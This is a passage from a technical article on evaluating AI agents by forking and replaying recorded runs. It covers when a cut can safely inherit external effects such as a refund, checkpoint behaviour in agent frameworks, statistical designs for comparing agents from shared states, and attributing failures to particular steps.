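Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in success rates between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating tasks reduces only the second term. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for similar new tasks | Standard error for these tasks only |
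|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

More tasks are therefore better for predicting performance on new ones, but repeated runs are necessary to measure how reliable the agent is on each task or to determine whether an edit to its history changed a particular outcome.

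The summary measure should match how people will use the agent. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed is $p^k$, a measure known as pass^k. For the refund agent, which succeeds in 70% of runs, the chance that three runs all succeed is 34%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. The chance that all succeed is more relevant to a shop, where each attempt is a real refund. The chance of at least one success suits a programmer who can test three proposed fixes and keep any that works.

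A report should give the number of tasks, the runs and successes for each task, the seeds and sampling settings, the dates, and how crashed runs were handled. It should also say whether the interval covers new tasks or only the ones tested. The calculation for new tasks has to group runs by task, because treating five runs of each of 100 tasks as 500 independent tasks would make the interval much too narrow.

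## Choosing a safe point to fork

Running the refund agent 100 times from the start repeats the same early steps 100 times, and many runs may diverge before they reach the decision the experimenter wants to study. Forking avoids both problems by starting every continuation from the same point. The journal up to that point is easy to copy, but whether the new run can safely continue depends on what the original run had already done to the outside world.

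### Copying the past and continuing from it

If a journal $L$ has entries $e_1$ to $e_n$, a fork at cut $k$ starts with

$$\mathrm{prefix}(L, k) = (e_1, \dots, e_k).$$

The software gives the new run its own identifier, records the parent run and the cut, rebuilds the program's state from the copied entries, and resumes live execution. In ActiveGraph, as Nakajima describes it, the copied entries keep their original identifiers and later entries get new ones. Anyone with both journals can therefore check that the two runs share a history, and a comparison tool can list what differs after the cut.

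Copying takes little compute because the software reads recorded results instead of calling models and tools again. But the entries after the cut, the *discarded suffix*, may describe events that really happened, such as the refund.

### Three cuts around the refund

In the twelve-entry journal, entry 7 is the model's decision to refund the kettle, entry 8 is the request to the payment service, and entry 9 is the confirmation.

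| Cut | What the new run inherits | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| After entry 7, before the request | The decision to refund, but no payment | The program sends the refund, which is safe with a fresh test ledger but may pay the customer twice on the real service |
| After entry 8, between request and outcome | A request with no known result | Retrying may pay twice, and skipping the payment may leave the customer without a refund |
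| After entry 9, with the outcome recorded | The request and its confirmation | The program can go on to the closing message, as long as it doesn't send the refund again |

A cut after entry 7 keeps the original model's decision. To let a different model decide, the experimenter should cut after entry 5, when the order record has arrived. A cut after entry 6 would separate a model request from its answer.

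Checking the payment ledger and retrying only if it shows no refund doesn't make the cut after entry 8 safe, because the original request may still go through after the check. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this kind of recovery with nine models in a sandbox of simulated services. When a service had carried out an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked first, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of attempts. When the original request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of attempts because the check found nothing.

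Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this. The refund request might never arrive, or it might arrive an hour late. During that hour, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty ledger in both cases. It must retry within the hour to complete the refund in the first case, but the same retry issues the refund twice in the second. Waiting works only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. A fork after entry 8 therefore has to wait for a known outcome or move to another cut.

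The outcome of the refund is known after entry 9, but the environment must also reflect it. If the experimenter restores a database snapshot from before the refund was paid, the conversation will contain a confirmation while the database shows no refund. An agent that checks the order again may then try to issue the refund a second time.

### Three descriptions of an effect

Labels such as "cached" or "safe to retry" mix up separate questions. Nakajima therefore describes each outside call in three ways.

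| Description | Question | Possible values | The refund after entry 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External footprint | What did the call change outside, and can anyone repair it? | Pure, idempotent, compensatable, one-shot, unknown | Idempotent, if the payment service honours operation key K1 |
| Replay source | Where can a replay get the result? | Deterministic, recorded, uncaptured | Recorded |
| Lifecycle | Did the call finish? | Requested, committed, failed, unknown | Committed |

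A *pure* effect changes nothing outside the program. An *idempotent* effect makes no further change when repeated under the same key. A *compensatable* effect is one that another action can offset, and a *one-shot* effect is irreversible or too risky to repeat. Without a key, the refund would count as one-shot.

A model call can be both recorded and one-shot. A replay reads the answer from the journal without a new charge, but the provider has already charged for the original call. An idempotent call may also have a result that the recorder didn't capture. If the recorder lost the refund confirmation, sending K1 again might leave the ledger unchanged but return a different receipt number or time, so a strict replay couldn't use the new reply in place of the lost one.

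Compensation also may not undo every effect of an action. The shop could charge the customer 40 dollars to cancel a mistaken refund, but the bank may already have sent a notification about the refund. Whether the notification matters depends on what the experimenter wants to claim about the fork.

### Four properties of a fork

Nakajima separates four claims that an experimenter might make about a cut. The claims build on the earlier distinction between rebuilding a state, rerunning a program and matching the outside world.

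| Property | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Projection replay | The copied entries rebuild the same selected state | The journal is well formed and its order is fixed |
| Strict execution replay | The program can execute the prefix again without live calls | Every result it needs is recorded or deterministic, and no inherited call has an open or unknown outcome |
| External continuation | The new run can carry on acting | Strict execution replay holds, the environment matches the prefix, and the software never repeats an inherited one-shot effect |
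| Counterfactual world | Chosen facts about the world are as they would be if the discarded suffix had never happened | External continuation holds, and no discarded effect has changed those facts without repair |

The last property needs a list of facts to compare, which Nakajima writes as $\Omega$. It might include payments, delivered messages and provider charges. The claim is that, for every observation $\omega$ in $\Omega$,

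$$\omega(W_{\text{actual}}) = \omega(W_{\text{without the suffix}}).$$

Suppose the experimenter forks the finished refund run after entry 7. The discarded payment doesn't matter if $\Omega$ contains only delivered emails, but if $\Omega$ contains the payment ledger, the two worlds differ by 40 dollars until someone reconciles it. A discarded one-shot effect that touches $\Omega$ rules out the claim altogether.

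Nakajima's software rates each cut as sound, conditional or unsound for each property. *Sound* means the recorded evidence meets the conditions, *conditional* means the experimenter still has something to do, and *unsound* means the software should refuse the claim. A cut after entry 9 is sound for projection replay but conditional for external continuation, because the new run must use the recorded results of the inherited calls. The software does not check that the environment matches the prefix, so the experimenter has to.

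### An audit of 317,296 cuts

Nakajima applied these rules to 5,540 archived ActiveGraph logs containing 311,756 events. A log with $n$ events has $n+1$ possible cuts, including one before the first event and one after the last, so the logs have 317,296 possible cuts in total.

| Property | Sound | Conditional | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection replay | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| External continuation | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
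| Counterfactual world | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

Every cut could rebuild its selected state, as expected for well-formed logs with a fixed order. The 36,251 cuts that were unsound for continuation each left a model request without its response. In 36,227 of them, the response was the next event after the cut. In the other 24, a failed run had ended on the request. The 120,969 conditional cuts came after at least one completed model call, so a new run would have to use the recorded response.

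None of the 160,076 sound continuation cuts came after an external request. Of these cuts, 150,230 were in the 617 runs that made no recognised external request. The other 4,923 runs had 9,846, an average of two each. Under the same rules, the refund run has two sound cuts (one before and one after its start entry), six conditional cuts and five unsound ones. An experimenter who wants to fork partway through a run will therefore almost always need a conditional cut.

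The counterfactual results look worse partly because the audit used a broad $\Omega$. It treated each model call as a one-shot effect, since a call costs money even if it changes nothing else. The logs also had no labels for separating provider charges from other effects. The 142,894 unsound cuts therefore don't mean that agents sent that many payments or messages. Many of these cuts might be acceptable to an experimenter who doesn't mind having paid for the original model calls.

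The verdicts also depend on recognising external calls. The software treated unknown event types as internal and listed them for a person to check. If one of those types included an external call, such as a payment, some of the sound verdicts would be wrong. The same logs all received the lowest evidence grade, even though most of the runs had passed an outside check.

Nakajima also examined the 121 forks that users of the runtime had made. All 16,625 copied events matched the originals in identifier, type, actor, content, cause and time, which is good evidence that the copying works. But every fork came at the end of a game round, and none of the copied prefixes contained an external request, so the forks didn't test the harder case, in which a new run inherits a model call or a payment.

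A separate demonstration tested once whether a fork could reuse a recorded model answer without calling the model again. The parent run called a scripted stand-in for a model, and the fork started after the recorded answer. A counter showed one call in the parent and none in the fork. Because the stand-in ran offline, the result shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliably it would work with a real provider.

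Nakajima created ActiveGraph, and the logs, forks and demonstration all come from it or its companion software. The audit reports weaknesses in the runtime, but it can't show how common unsafe cuts are in other systems.

### What frameworks do when they go back

LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, divides a program into steps called nodes and saves checkpoints between them. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, going back to a checkpoint keeps the results of earlier nodes but runs all later nodes again, including their model calls, API requests and pauses for human input. LangGraph calls this "replay", although it makes new calls instead of reusing recorded results. Forking does the same after the user changes the saved state. If an experimenter goes back to just before the refund node, LangGraph will call the payment tool again.

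The size of a node also matters because an interrupted run resumes from the beginning of the node where it stopped, as LangChain's *Durable execution* explains. If one node pays the refund and then writes the closing message, an interruption while it writes the message can cause a second payment. LangChain recommends putting each of these operations in its own *task*, whose saved result LangGraph can reuse. A task that started but didn't finish will run again, so the payment still needs an idempotency key or a check for an existing refund.

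Checkpoints also limit where an experimenter can fork. By default, LangGraph saves one checkpoint for a whole subgraph, which is a group of nodes that a developer packages together, so an experimenter can't fork between its steps. Giving the subgraph its own checkpoint history solves this. LangGraph can save checkpoints before the next node starts, in the background while that node runs, or only when the run ends or pauses. The first setting is slower, but it suits evaluations because a crash can't destroy the checkpoint the experimenter needs.

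Google's Agent Development Kit has a similar gap. Its *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that rewinding restores the state of one session but leaves the developer to handle external systems. Rewinding also doesn't restore data shared across a user's sessions or the whole application. If one continuation saves a note about the customer in this shared data, the next may read it even after the experimenter rewinds the session.

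Language models make these gaps more dangerous because a model may write a slightly different request the second time. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. After the transfer, they restored the agent to an earlier checkpoint. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent made up a new reference number, so the bank treated the repeated request as a new transfer. This did not happen in any of the ten trials without a restore. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed ensured that each tool action would take effect exactly once.

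Few systems can reverse effects such as payments, messages and deletions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

### A procedure for forking

1. Choose the property that the fork has to satisfy and, for a counterfactual claim, list the facts in $\Omega$.
2. Give each continuation its own copy of every service it can change, such as a test payment ledger.
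3. Wait for open calls to finish, then save the journal position and the state snapshot together.
4. Refuse any cut with an open or unknown request.
5. Return recorded results for inherited calls, and block the program from sending those calls again.
6. Give each new action an idempotency key, and use the same key for every retry.
7. Check the parent journal again just before the new run starts.
8. Issue a fork receipt.

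The second step, sandboxing, removes most of the danger. If each continuation has its own order database and payment ledger, an unwanted refund affects only that continuation's copies. Planarian, described by Guo and colleagues, carries out the third step by blocking new calls and waiting for pending ones to finish before it takes a snapshot.

Keys protect against duplicate actions that a sandbox can't prevent, such as a second payment within the same test ledger. In tests on four models, Li found that offering a key for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The agent's program should therefore create and store the key instead of relying on the model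 to remember it.

After a fork, the key for each new action should include the new run's identifier. Without it, two continuations that share a test payment service could both request a refund for the kettle under key K1. The service would pay the first and return the same confirmation to the second, which would appear to have made a refund without changing anything. An action inherited from before the cut keeps its old key.

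Some services don't accept idempotency keys. For actions such as charging a card, AWS recommends allowing at most one attempt and turning off retries. The action may then never happen, but the experimenter can mark the run as interrupted instead of risking a second charge.

The software also has to detect when a copied call refers to an action that has already happened. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for the purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider another supplier. If the restored approval call has lost its link to the original approval, the software can't determine whether to reuse that approval or ask for a second one. The call's wording isn't enough to decide this,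 because the school might want two laptops.

One algorithm lists every allowed way to finish the task and rejects a fork if it would make a required result impossible. Whether a fork is safe can change while other calls are running, so the software checks the record again as the fork takes effect. Properties of the checker have been proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and it has been tested on constructed cases. However, the method needs a complete description of the allowed actions. For a small evaluation, it is simpler to stop the parent run and fork when nothing else is active.

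Permissions can also change after a checkpoint. When the system in *Agent libOS* (2026) forks a run, it discards actions that the model had requested but that had not started, and removes permissions that have since expired or been withdrawn. In an evaluation, the contract snapshot normally fixes the permissions, so the receipt should list any that the software removed.

A *fork receipt* records what the new run inherited and under what conditions it may continue. Nakajima proposes that a request to fork journal $L$ at cut $k$ for property $P$ should produce a new run with a receipt, a refusal with a reason, or a list of conditions to meet. For a fork after the refund confirmation, the receipt might look like this, with invented digests:

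| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Parent and new run | r7, r12 |
| Cut | After entry 9; parent journal checked up to entry 12 |
| Property | External continuation |
| Digest of the copied entries | 6e02 |
| Starting environment | Snapshot 9ab4, with one refund of 40 dollars in the test ledger |
| Inherited calls | Two model calls, one order lookup, one refund under key K1 |
| Condition | Return the recorded results and send none of these calls again |
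| Change in the new run | A different instruction for the closing message |
| Inherited calls sent again | 0, counted after the run |

The note "checked up to entry 12" matters because the parent journal can still grow. If the payment service later withdraws its confirmation, a new entry 13 will make the refund's outcome unknown, and the software should refuse the fork. A signature on the receipt makes edits detectable but doesn't prove that the test ledger contained one refund. The experimenter has to confirm that by querying the restored ledger before the new run's first live call.

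## Comparing agents from an identical state

When two agents each continue the refund run several times from a safe fork, a difference in their success rates can't be due to different earlier steps. But the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on which states the experimenter restores and who wrote the history in them.

### The effect of one change

Let $s$ be a restored state, made up of the environment, the running processes and the history that the agent reads. Let $V_A(s)$ be the probability that agent A passes the task when it continues from $s$, and $V_B(s)$ the same for agent B. The effect of switching from A to B at that state is

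$$\delta(s) = V_B(s) - V_A(s).$$

One pair of continuations isn't enough to estimate this number, because either agent may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. The experimenter estimates it from many continuations and then averages over a set of states. The same definition applies to a change in prompt, tool or history, where A and B are the same model with and without the change.

The runs being compared should differ only in the declared factor. Two commercial agents often have different models, programs and instructions, so a comparison between them applies to the whole package. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* also requires the experimenter to fix which actors belong to the system under test and which ones the test supplies. If agent B has its own fraud-checking helper and agent A uses one from the test, the comparison is partly between the helpers.

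Editing a history requires care because an earlier mistake can affect both the conversation and the world. Suppose the agent refunded the mug, and an experimenter deletes the mistake from the conversation but doesn't change the payment ledger. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain, this estimates a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of what the agent reads while the world stays fixed. The ledger still shows a 15-dollar refund that the conversation never mentions, which might never happen in an ordinary run. To estimate the mistake's total effect, the experimenter has to fork before it happened or change the history and the ledger together.

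### From the fork onward and over the whole task

An agent can outperform another from every state they share and still do worse on the full task. Suppose the first lookup returns either the kettle's record or a list of the customer's orders, depending on how the agent searches.

| | Kettle's record | List of orders |
|---|---|---|
| How often A gets there | 80% | 20% |
| How often B gets there | 50% | 50% |
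| A's success rate from there | 90% | 30% |
| B's success rate from there | 95% | 50% |

B does better from both states, but over the whole task A succeeds 78% of the time and B only 72.5%, because B reaches the harder state more often. If $d_A(s)$ and $d_B(s)$ are the frequencies with which the agents reach each state, the whole difference splits into

$$\underbrace{\sum_s d_B V_B - \sum_s d_A V_A}_{\text{whole task: } -5.5} = \underbrace{\sum_s d_A\,(V_B - V_A)}_{\text{onward from A's states: } +8} + \underbrace{\sum_s (d_B - d_A)\,V_B}_{\text{reaching other states: } -13.5}$$

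in percentage points. Forking A's runs after the lookup measures only the 8-point gain. That figure is correct for the steps after the lookup, but a shop that replaced A with B would complete fewer refunds. A choice between agents for real use therefore needs full runs from the start as well.

In this example, the choice of fork points can produce almost any gain between 5 points, if all forks start from the kettle's record, and 20 points, if all start from the list of orders. Forks from B's runs would give a gain of 12.5 points. Someone who forks only failed runs will fork mostly from the list of orders, where B's advantage is largest. Some of those runs also failed through bad luck, so even the original agent would often do better on a second attempt.

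The safest approach is to set the rule for choosing fork points before seeing any results, for example "after the first tool result in every run". A rule such as "after the tenth model call" excludes every run that ended sooner, so evaluators should report how many runs had no eligible fork point.

### Continuing someone else's history

When agent B continues a run that agent A started, the conversation contains A's messages instead of B's own. B may inherit a plan it wouldn't have made or a search it would have worded differently. Forks from A's runs therefore tend to favour A, which continues from its own work. They can also favour B if A has already completed the part of the task that is hardest for B.

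Models respond differently to a claim depending on who seems to have written it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Changing the role raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. The traces were short pieces of mathematics and logic, so the effect on a long agent run could be quite different.

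An experimenter can look for this bias by forking both agents' runs and having both agents continue each one:

| Author of the prefix | A continues | B continues | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 66% | −4 points |
| B | 62% | 74% | +12 points |

These invented results fit a 4-point lead for B and an 8-point advantage for whichever agent continues its own history. They would also fit if B's runs reach states that suit B. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by giving the agent the same state and text twice, with the history labeled once as its own and once as another agent's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment with both this label swap and handovers in each direction, but nobody has run it.

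### How many states and continuations

Suppose the experimenter restores $N$ states and runs $m$ continuations per agent from each. If agent A passes a share $\bar{Y}_{Ai}$ of its continuations from state $i$, and B passes $\bar{Y}_{Bi}$, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{Y}_{Bi} - \bar{Y}_{Ai}\right).$$

Part of the uncertainty in comparing agents A and B comes from the choice of states. Let A's true success rate have mean $\mu_A$ and variance $\tau_A^2$ across states, let B's have mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\tau_B^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two rates. This correlation is high when the same states are hard for both agents. The true difference between the rates then has variance $\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\rho\tau_A\tau_B$ across states.

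The rest comes from the continuations. From a state with success rate $p$, the average of $m$ independent continuations has variance $p(1-p)/m$. Since the mean of $p^2$ across states is $\mu^2 + \tau^2$, the mean of $p(1-p)$ is $\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2$. Together,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\rho\tau_A\tau_B}{N} + \frac{\mu_A(1-\mu_A) - \tau_A^2 + \mu_B(1-\mu_B) - \tau_B^2}{Nm}.$$

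If each agent instead gets its own separate set of $N$ states, the term with $\rho$ disappears.

Take 50 states and eight continuations, mean success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, a variance across states of 0.09 for each agent, and a correlation of 0.8. With shared states, the variance is

$$\frac{0.18 - 0.144}{50} + \frac{0.16 + 0.15}{400} = 0.00072 + 0.000775 \approx 0.0015,$$

so the standard error is about 0.039. With separate states it is about 0.066.

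| Design | Continuations in total | Standard error | 95% interval for a gain of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 shared states, 8 per agent | 800 | 0.039 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| 50 separate states per agent, 8 each | 800 | 0.066 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| 50 shared states, 16 per agent | 1,600 | 0.033 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 100 shared states, 8 per agent | 1,600 | 0.027 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

With 800 continuations, the interval excludes zero only if the agents share their states. Separate sets would need about 147 states per agent to match the shared design. Doubling the number of states also helps more than doubling the continuations, although new states cost more to produce. If $c$ is the cost of producing a state relative to one continuation, the most efficient number of continuations per agent is

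$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{0.31}{0.036}},$$

which is about four when a state costs as much as four continuations.

The experimenter can analyse the results without knowing $\rho$. Dividing the standard deviation of the $N$ observed differences by $\sqrt{N}$ gives a standard error that already reflects $\rho$.

This calculation assumes that the states are independent, but several forks of one task are not. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment with 864 continuations in each condition, six for each of 144 tasks. If the correlation within a task is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$, so the 864 continuations give about as much information as 432 independent ones.

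### Sharing the random numbers

Giving both agents the same random numbers, a technique called *common random numbers*, can reduce the noise further. It is easiest to apply in the environment, where a payment service that fails at random can fail on the same calls for both agents. Suppose that from a given state, A passes 50% of the time and B passes 60% of the time. If their continuations are independent, the difference between their results has variance $0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49$. With ideal coupling, B passes whenever A does, so their results differ only 10% of the time and the variance falls to $0.1 - 0.1^2 = 0.09$. The expected difference stays the same.

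The *Gumbel-max* method extends this to the model's choice of tokens. The software draws a random number $u_j$ between 0 and 1 for every possible token $j$, converts it to noise $g_j$, adds the noise to the logarithm of the token's probability $p_j$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_j\,(\ln p_j + g_j), \qquad g_j = -\ln(-\ln u_j).$$

This procedure picks each token with exactly its own probability. To couple two agents, the software uses the same noise for both.

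Suppose A searches by "order" with probability 0.7 and by "customer" with probability 0.3, while B's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the totals for two draws of the noise.

| Noise for "order" and "customer" | A's totals | A's choice | B's totals | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.14 and −0.30 | order | 0.28 and −0.71 | order |
| 0.20 and 1.30 | −0.16 and 0.10 | customer | −0.02 and −0.31 | order |

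The two agents choose different fields 38% of the time with independent sampling, but only 10% of the time with shared noise. When they differ under shared noise, each agent chooses the field to which it gives a higher probability than the other agent does. Oberst and Sontag (2019), who used Gumbel-max to model counterfactual outcomes, call this property *counterfactual stability*: the choice moves to another token only if that token's probability has risen relative to the original token's.

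Coupling loses most of its value once the two texts diverge. After A writes "customer" and B writes "order", their 30th tokens still share the same noise but belong to unrelated sentences, so the outcomes can become nearly independent again. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves this problem to future work. On a customer-service benchmark, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 52 of 56 regenerated model calls no longer matched the recorded path. Restarting the noise at each model call may recover some of the benefit, but only while the agents make comparable calls.

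Some comparisons can't use token coupling. Models with different vocabularies have no common list of tokens, and sampling at temperature zero has no noise to share. With hosted models, the provider normally controls the sampling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated three requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four comparable pairs of completions matched, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls.

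A pathwise claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened in one particular run, is less certain than a claim about rates. Several ways of sharing random numbers give every token the right probability but can produce different tokens in a given run. Using Gumbel-max means assuming that one of these ways is correct, and no amount of data on the two agents' separate success rates can confirm that assumption.

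### Repair or another roll of the dice

An agent that succeeds after a fix might have succeeded on a second attempt without it. *Repair or Resample?* (August 2026) examined how much of the apparent repair of multi-agent systems is due to this kind of chance. Its tool, SymTrace, restarts the system, supplies recorded results up to a chosen step, adds an instruction to the model request at that step, and lets the run continue live.

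Three multi-agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, each attempted 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. Three annotators independently marked the earliest step that led to each failure. They all chose the same step in 74% of cases, and a fourth annotator made the final decision.

The first experiment tested whether the same failure would recur. It did in 67.97% of full reruns and in 80.78% of replays that resumed at the marked step. It recurred on all three attempts in 41.42% of cases with reruns and 52.43% with replays. Every replayed prefix matched its record exactly, so the remaining variation came from the live part of the run or from the language model used to judge whether two failures were the same. In one case, Wikipedia returned a normal response in the original run but rejected the request during the replay because of a usage limit.

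In 71% of the cases, replay reused only two or three steps and raised the reproduction rate by about 10 points over rerunning. In cases with at least nine reused steps, the gain was about 26 points.

The second experiment compared ways of repairing the failures. Methods that restarted the task had up to three attempts, and methods that forked the run had one.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
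|---|---|---|
| Full rerun without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun with advice to check the failed answer | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Fork at the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Fork at a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Fork at a suspicious step, specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

Fixed rules and a language model flagged suspicious steps, using signs such as a repeated action or an error the agent had ignored. The advice then described the symptom and the evidence for it.

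Full reruns behaved much like new, independent attempts. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A rerun could also succeed without fixing the original fault. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but it couldn't get the weather data. In an unguided rerun, the agent answered "30%" and admitted that the figure came from general historical patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

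The last-step and random-step controls show that forking and trying once more can't alone explain the 20.15%. But they don't fully separate repair from resampling, because the targeted method changed both the step and the advice. Another attempt may have been more likely to succeed at the suspicious steps, whatever the advice. A better control would fork at the same suspicious step and give either no advice or only the general advice. The targeted runs made more model calls than the random-step runs (1,328 against 822), but they also repaired more failures per 1,000 calls (about 81 against 24).

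Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the missing control into a test of how well models diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run in a simulated retailer's back office, chooses one step $t$ and proposes a replacement $a'$ for the agent's action $a_t$. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, and the score is the difference in success rates:

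$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t).$$

Replaying the original action serves as a placebo because it includes the restart and the second chance but not the fix. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, with 51.3 points. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the test doesn't establish a ranking.

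Canale and Soulis also selected these failures in a way that raises the achievable score. They kept a failure only if the agent, restarted at an early checkpoint with its own action, succeeded in at most one of five continuations. Without help, the agent succeeded on average just 3.5% of the time on the retained failures. An agent that had failed through bad luck would often succeed on a retry, so a diagnosis could improve its success rate much less.

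Without a placebo, a success that comes from extra attempts can be mistaken for evidence that a step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) generates several replacements for a step and treats the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If each continuation has a 10% chance of succeeding whatever the replacement, five attempts have a $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ chance of at least one success.

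### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* starts by keeping the actions before a step, resampling that step with the same model, and measuring how often the continuations still end badly. It can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch the model.

Resampling an early step also changes every later step, so the cause is hard to locate. Suppose the refund agent's decisive error is the search by customer. Resampling an irrelevant greeting before the search will also rescue some runs, because the agent then has to search again. The tool therefore selects the latest step whose effect differs reliably from zero, called the *point of commitment*. Resampling after that step no longer rescues the run. With few continuations, the tool could miss a small but real effect at a later step and select a step that is too early.

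Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a wrong refund goes through only if the agent picks the wrong item and also skips a check, and each mistake has an independent 30% chance of recurring when resampled. If the experimenter keeps both mistakes, the run always fails. Resampling one lowers the failure rate to 30%, and resampling both lowers it to 9%. Each mistake seems to account for 70 percentage points when measured separately, but together they account for 91 points rather than 140.

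The *Shapley value* shares the effect by averaging over the orders in which someone could add the mistakes:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

for each. In a synthetic test with the same total of 0.91, *Causal Agent Replay* estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two responsible steps and about zero for an irrelevant one. In another synthetic case it found the decisive step out of three. These tests show that the estimators work when the causes are known and simple, but they don't measure the tool's accuracy on real agents.

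### Creating failures with a known cause

An experimenter can also start with a successful run and make it fail. This approach grew out of the dataset in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for which annotators marked the decisive errors in failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method that read the transcripts found the marked step only about 14% of the time. Disagreement over the labels makes this score hard to interpret, because a reader may choose a different step where a fix would have worked equally well.

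*Who&When Pro* exactly replays the start of a successful run, then injects an error at a known step. The resulting dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks and covers text and two other kinds of data. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains an error-finding method on the dataset, it includes only injections that turned a success into a failure and spans 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error.

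When an agent is stochastic, one failure after an injection doesn't establish that the injection caused it, even if the original run succeeded. If the refund agent succeeds 70% of the time from a given prefix, a harmless injection will still be followed by failure 30% of the time. Running the agent repeatedly from that prefix without the injection would measure this baseline failure rate. As a related check, *VERSE* (2026), a study of coding agents, replays a successful recorded run unmodified and requires it to pass again before injecting a fault. It counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

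Injected errors can also be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads each step of a run in isolation. It picked out the faulty step in 95–100% of runs from the two systems in *Who&When Pro* that record the agent's reasoning. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found the error in 58.8% of runs from one of those systems.

In that system, the reasoning stopped at the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. The models had learned to detect a side effect of the injection. The dataset can therefore be used to establish where the experimenter changed a run, but a high score on it doesn't show that a model can debug natural failures.

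### Changing the world or the memory

Coding agents inherit the results of their own earlier work, including any mistakes. *ChainSWE* (2026) tests the effect of this with sequences of bugs from 54 software repositories. In one condition, the test rebuilds the repository before each bug with the correct fixes for all earlier bugs. In another, the agent continues from the repository as it left it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that agents fixed 58.9% of bugs with the correct repository and 36.5% with the inherited one. The benchmark's developers attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited state.

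This experiment changes the repository the agent starts from, while the history-editing experiments change only the history it is given. The 22-point loss combines the harm from wrong fixes with any difficulty caused by correct but unusual code. It also depends on how many mistakes the agent made earlier, so a more careful agent would start from a better repository and should lose less.

Guanghui Min and colleagues studied the opposite case in *Toward Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the source of the TRACE continuations. Agents on long tasks often replace part of their conversation with a summary to save space. The agent continued from each of TRACE's 590 rebuilt states for up to five actions, three to five times with the summary and three to five times with the less compressed history.

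Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran the published analysis and reproduced its tables exactly. They report that the summary added 0.131 to a measure of execution trouble after one action and 0.509 after five, so the harm accumulates and a test of the next action alone would miss most of it. The continuations stopped after five actions, so the result doesn't show how many more tasks eventually failed. The comparison also relies on TRACE's unverified matching of states.

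### Whether causal claims should require a fork

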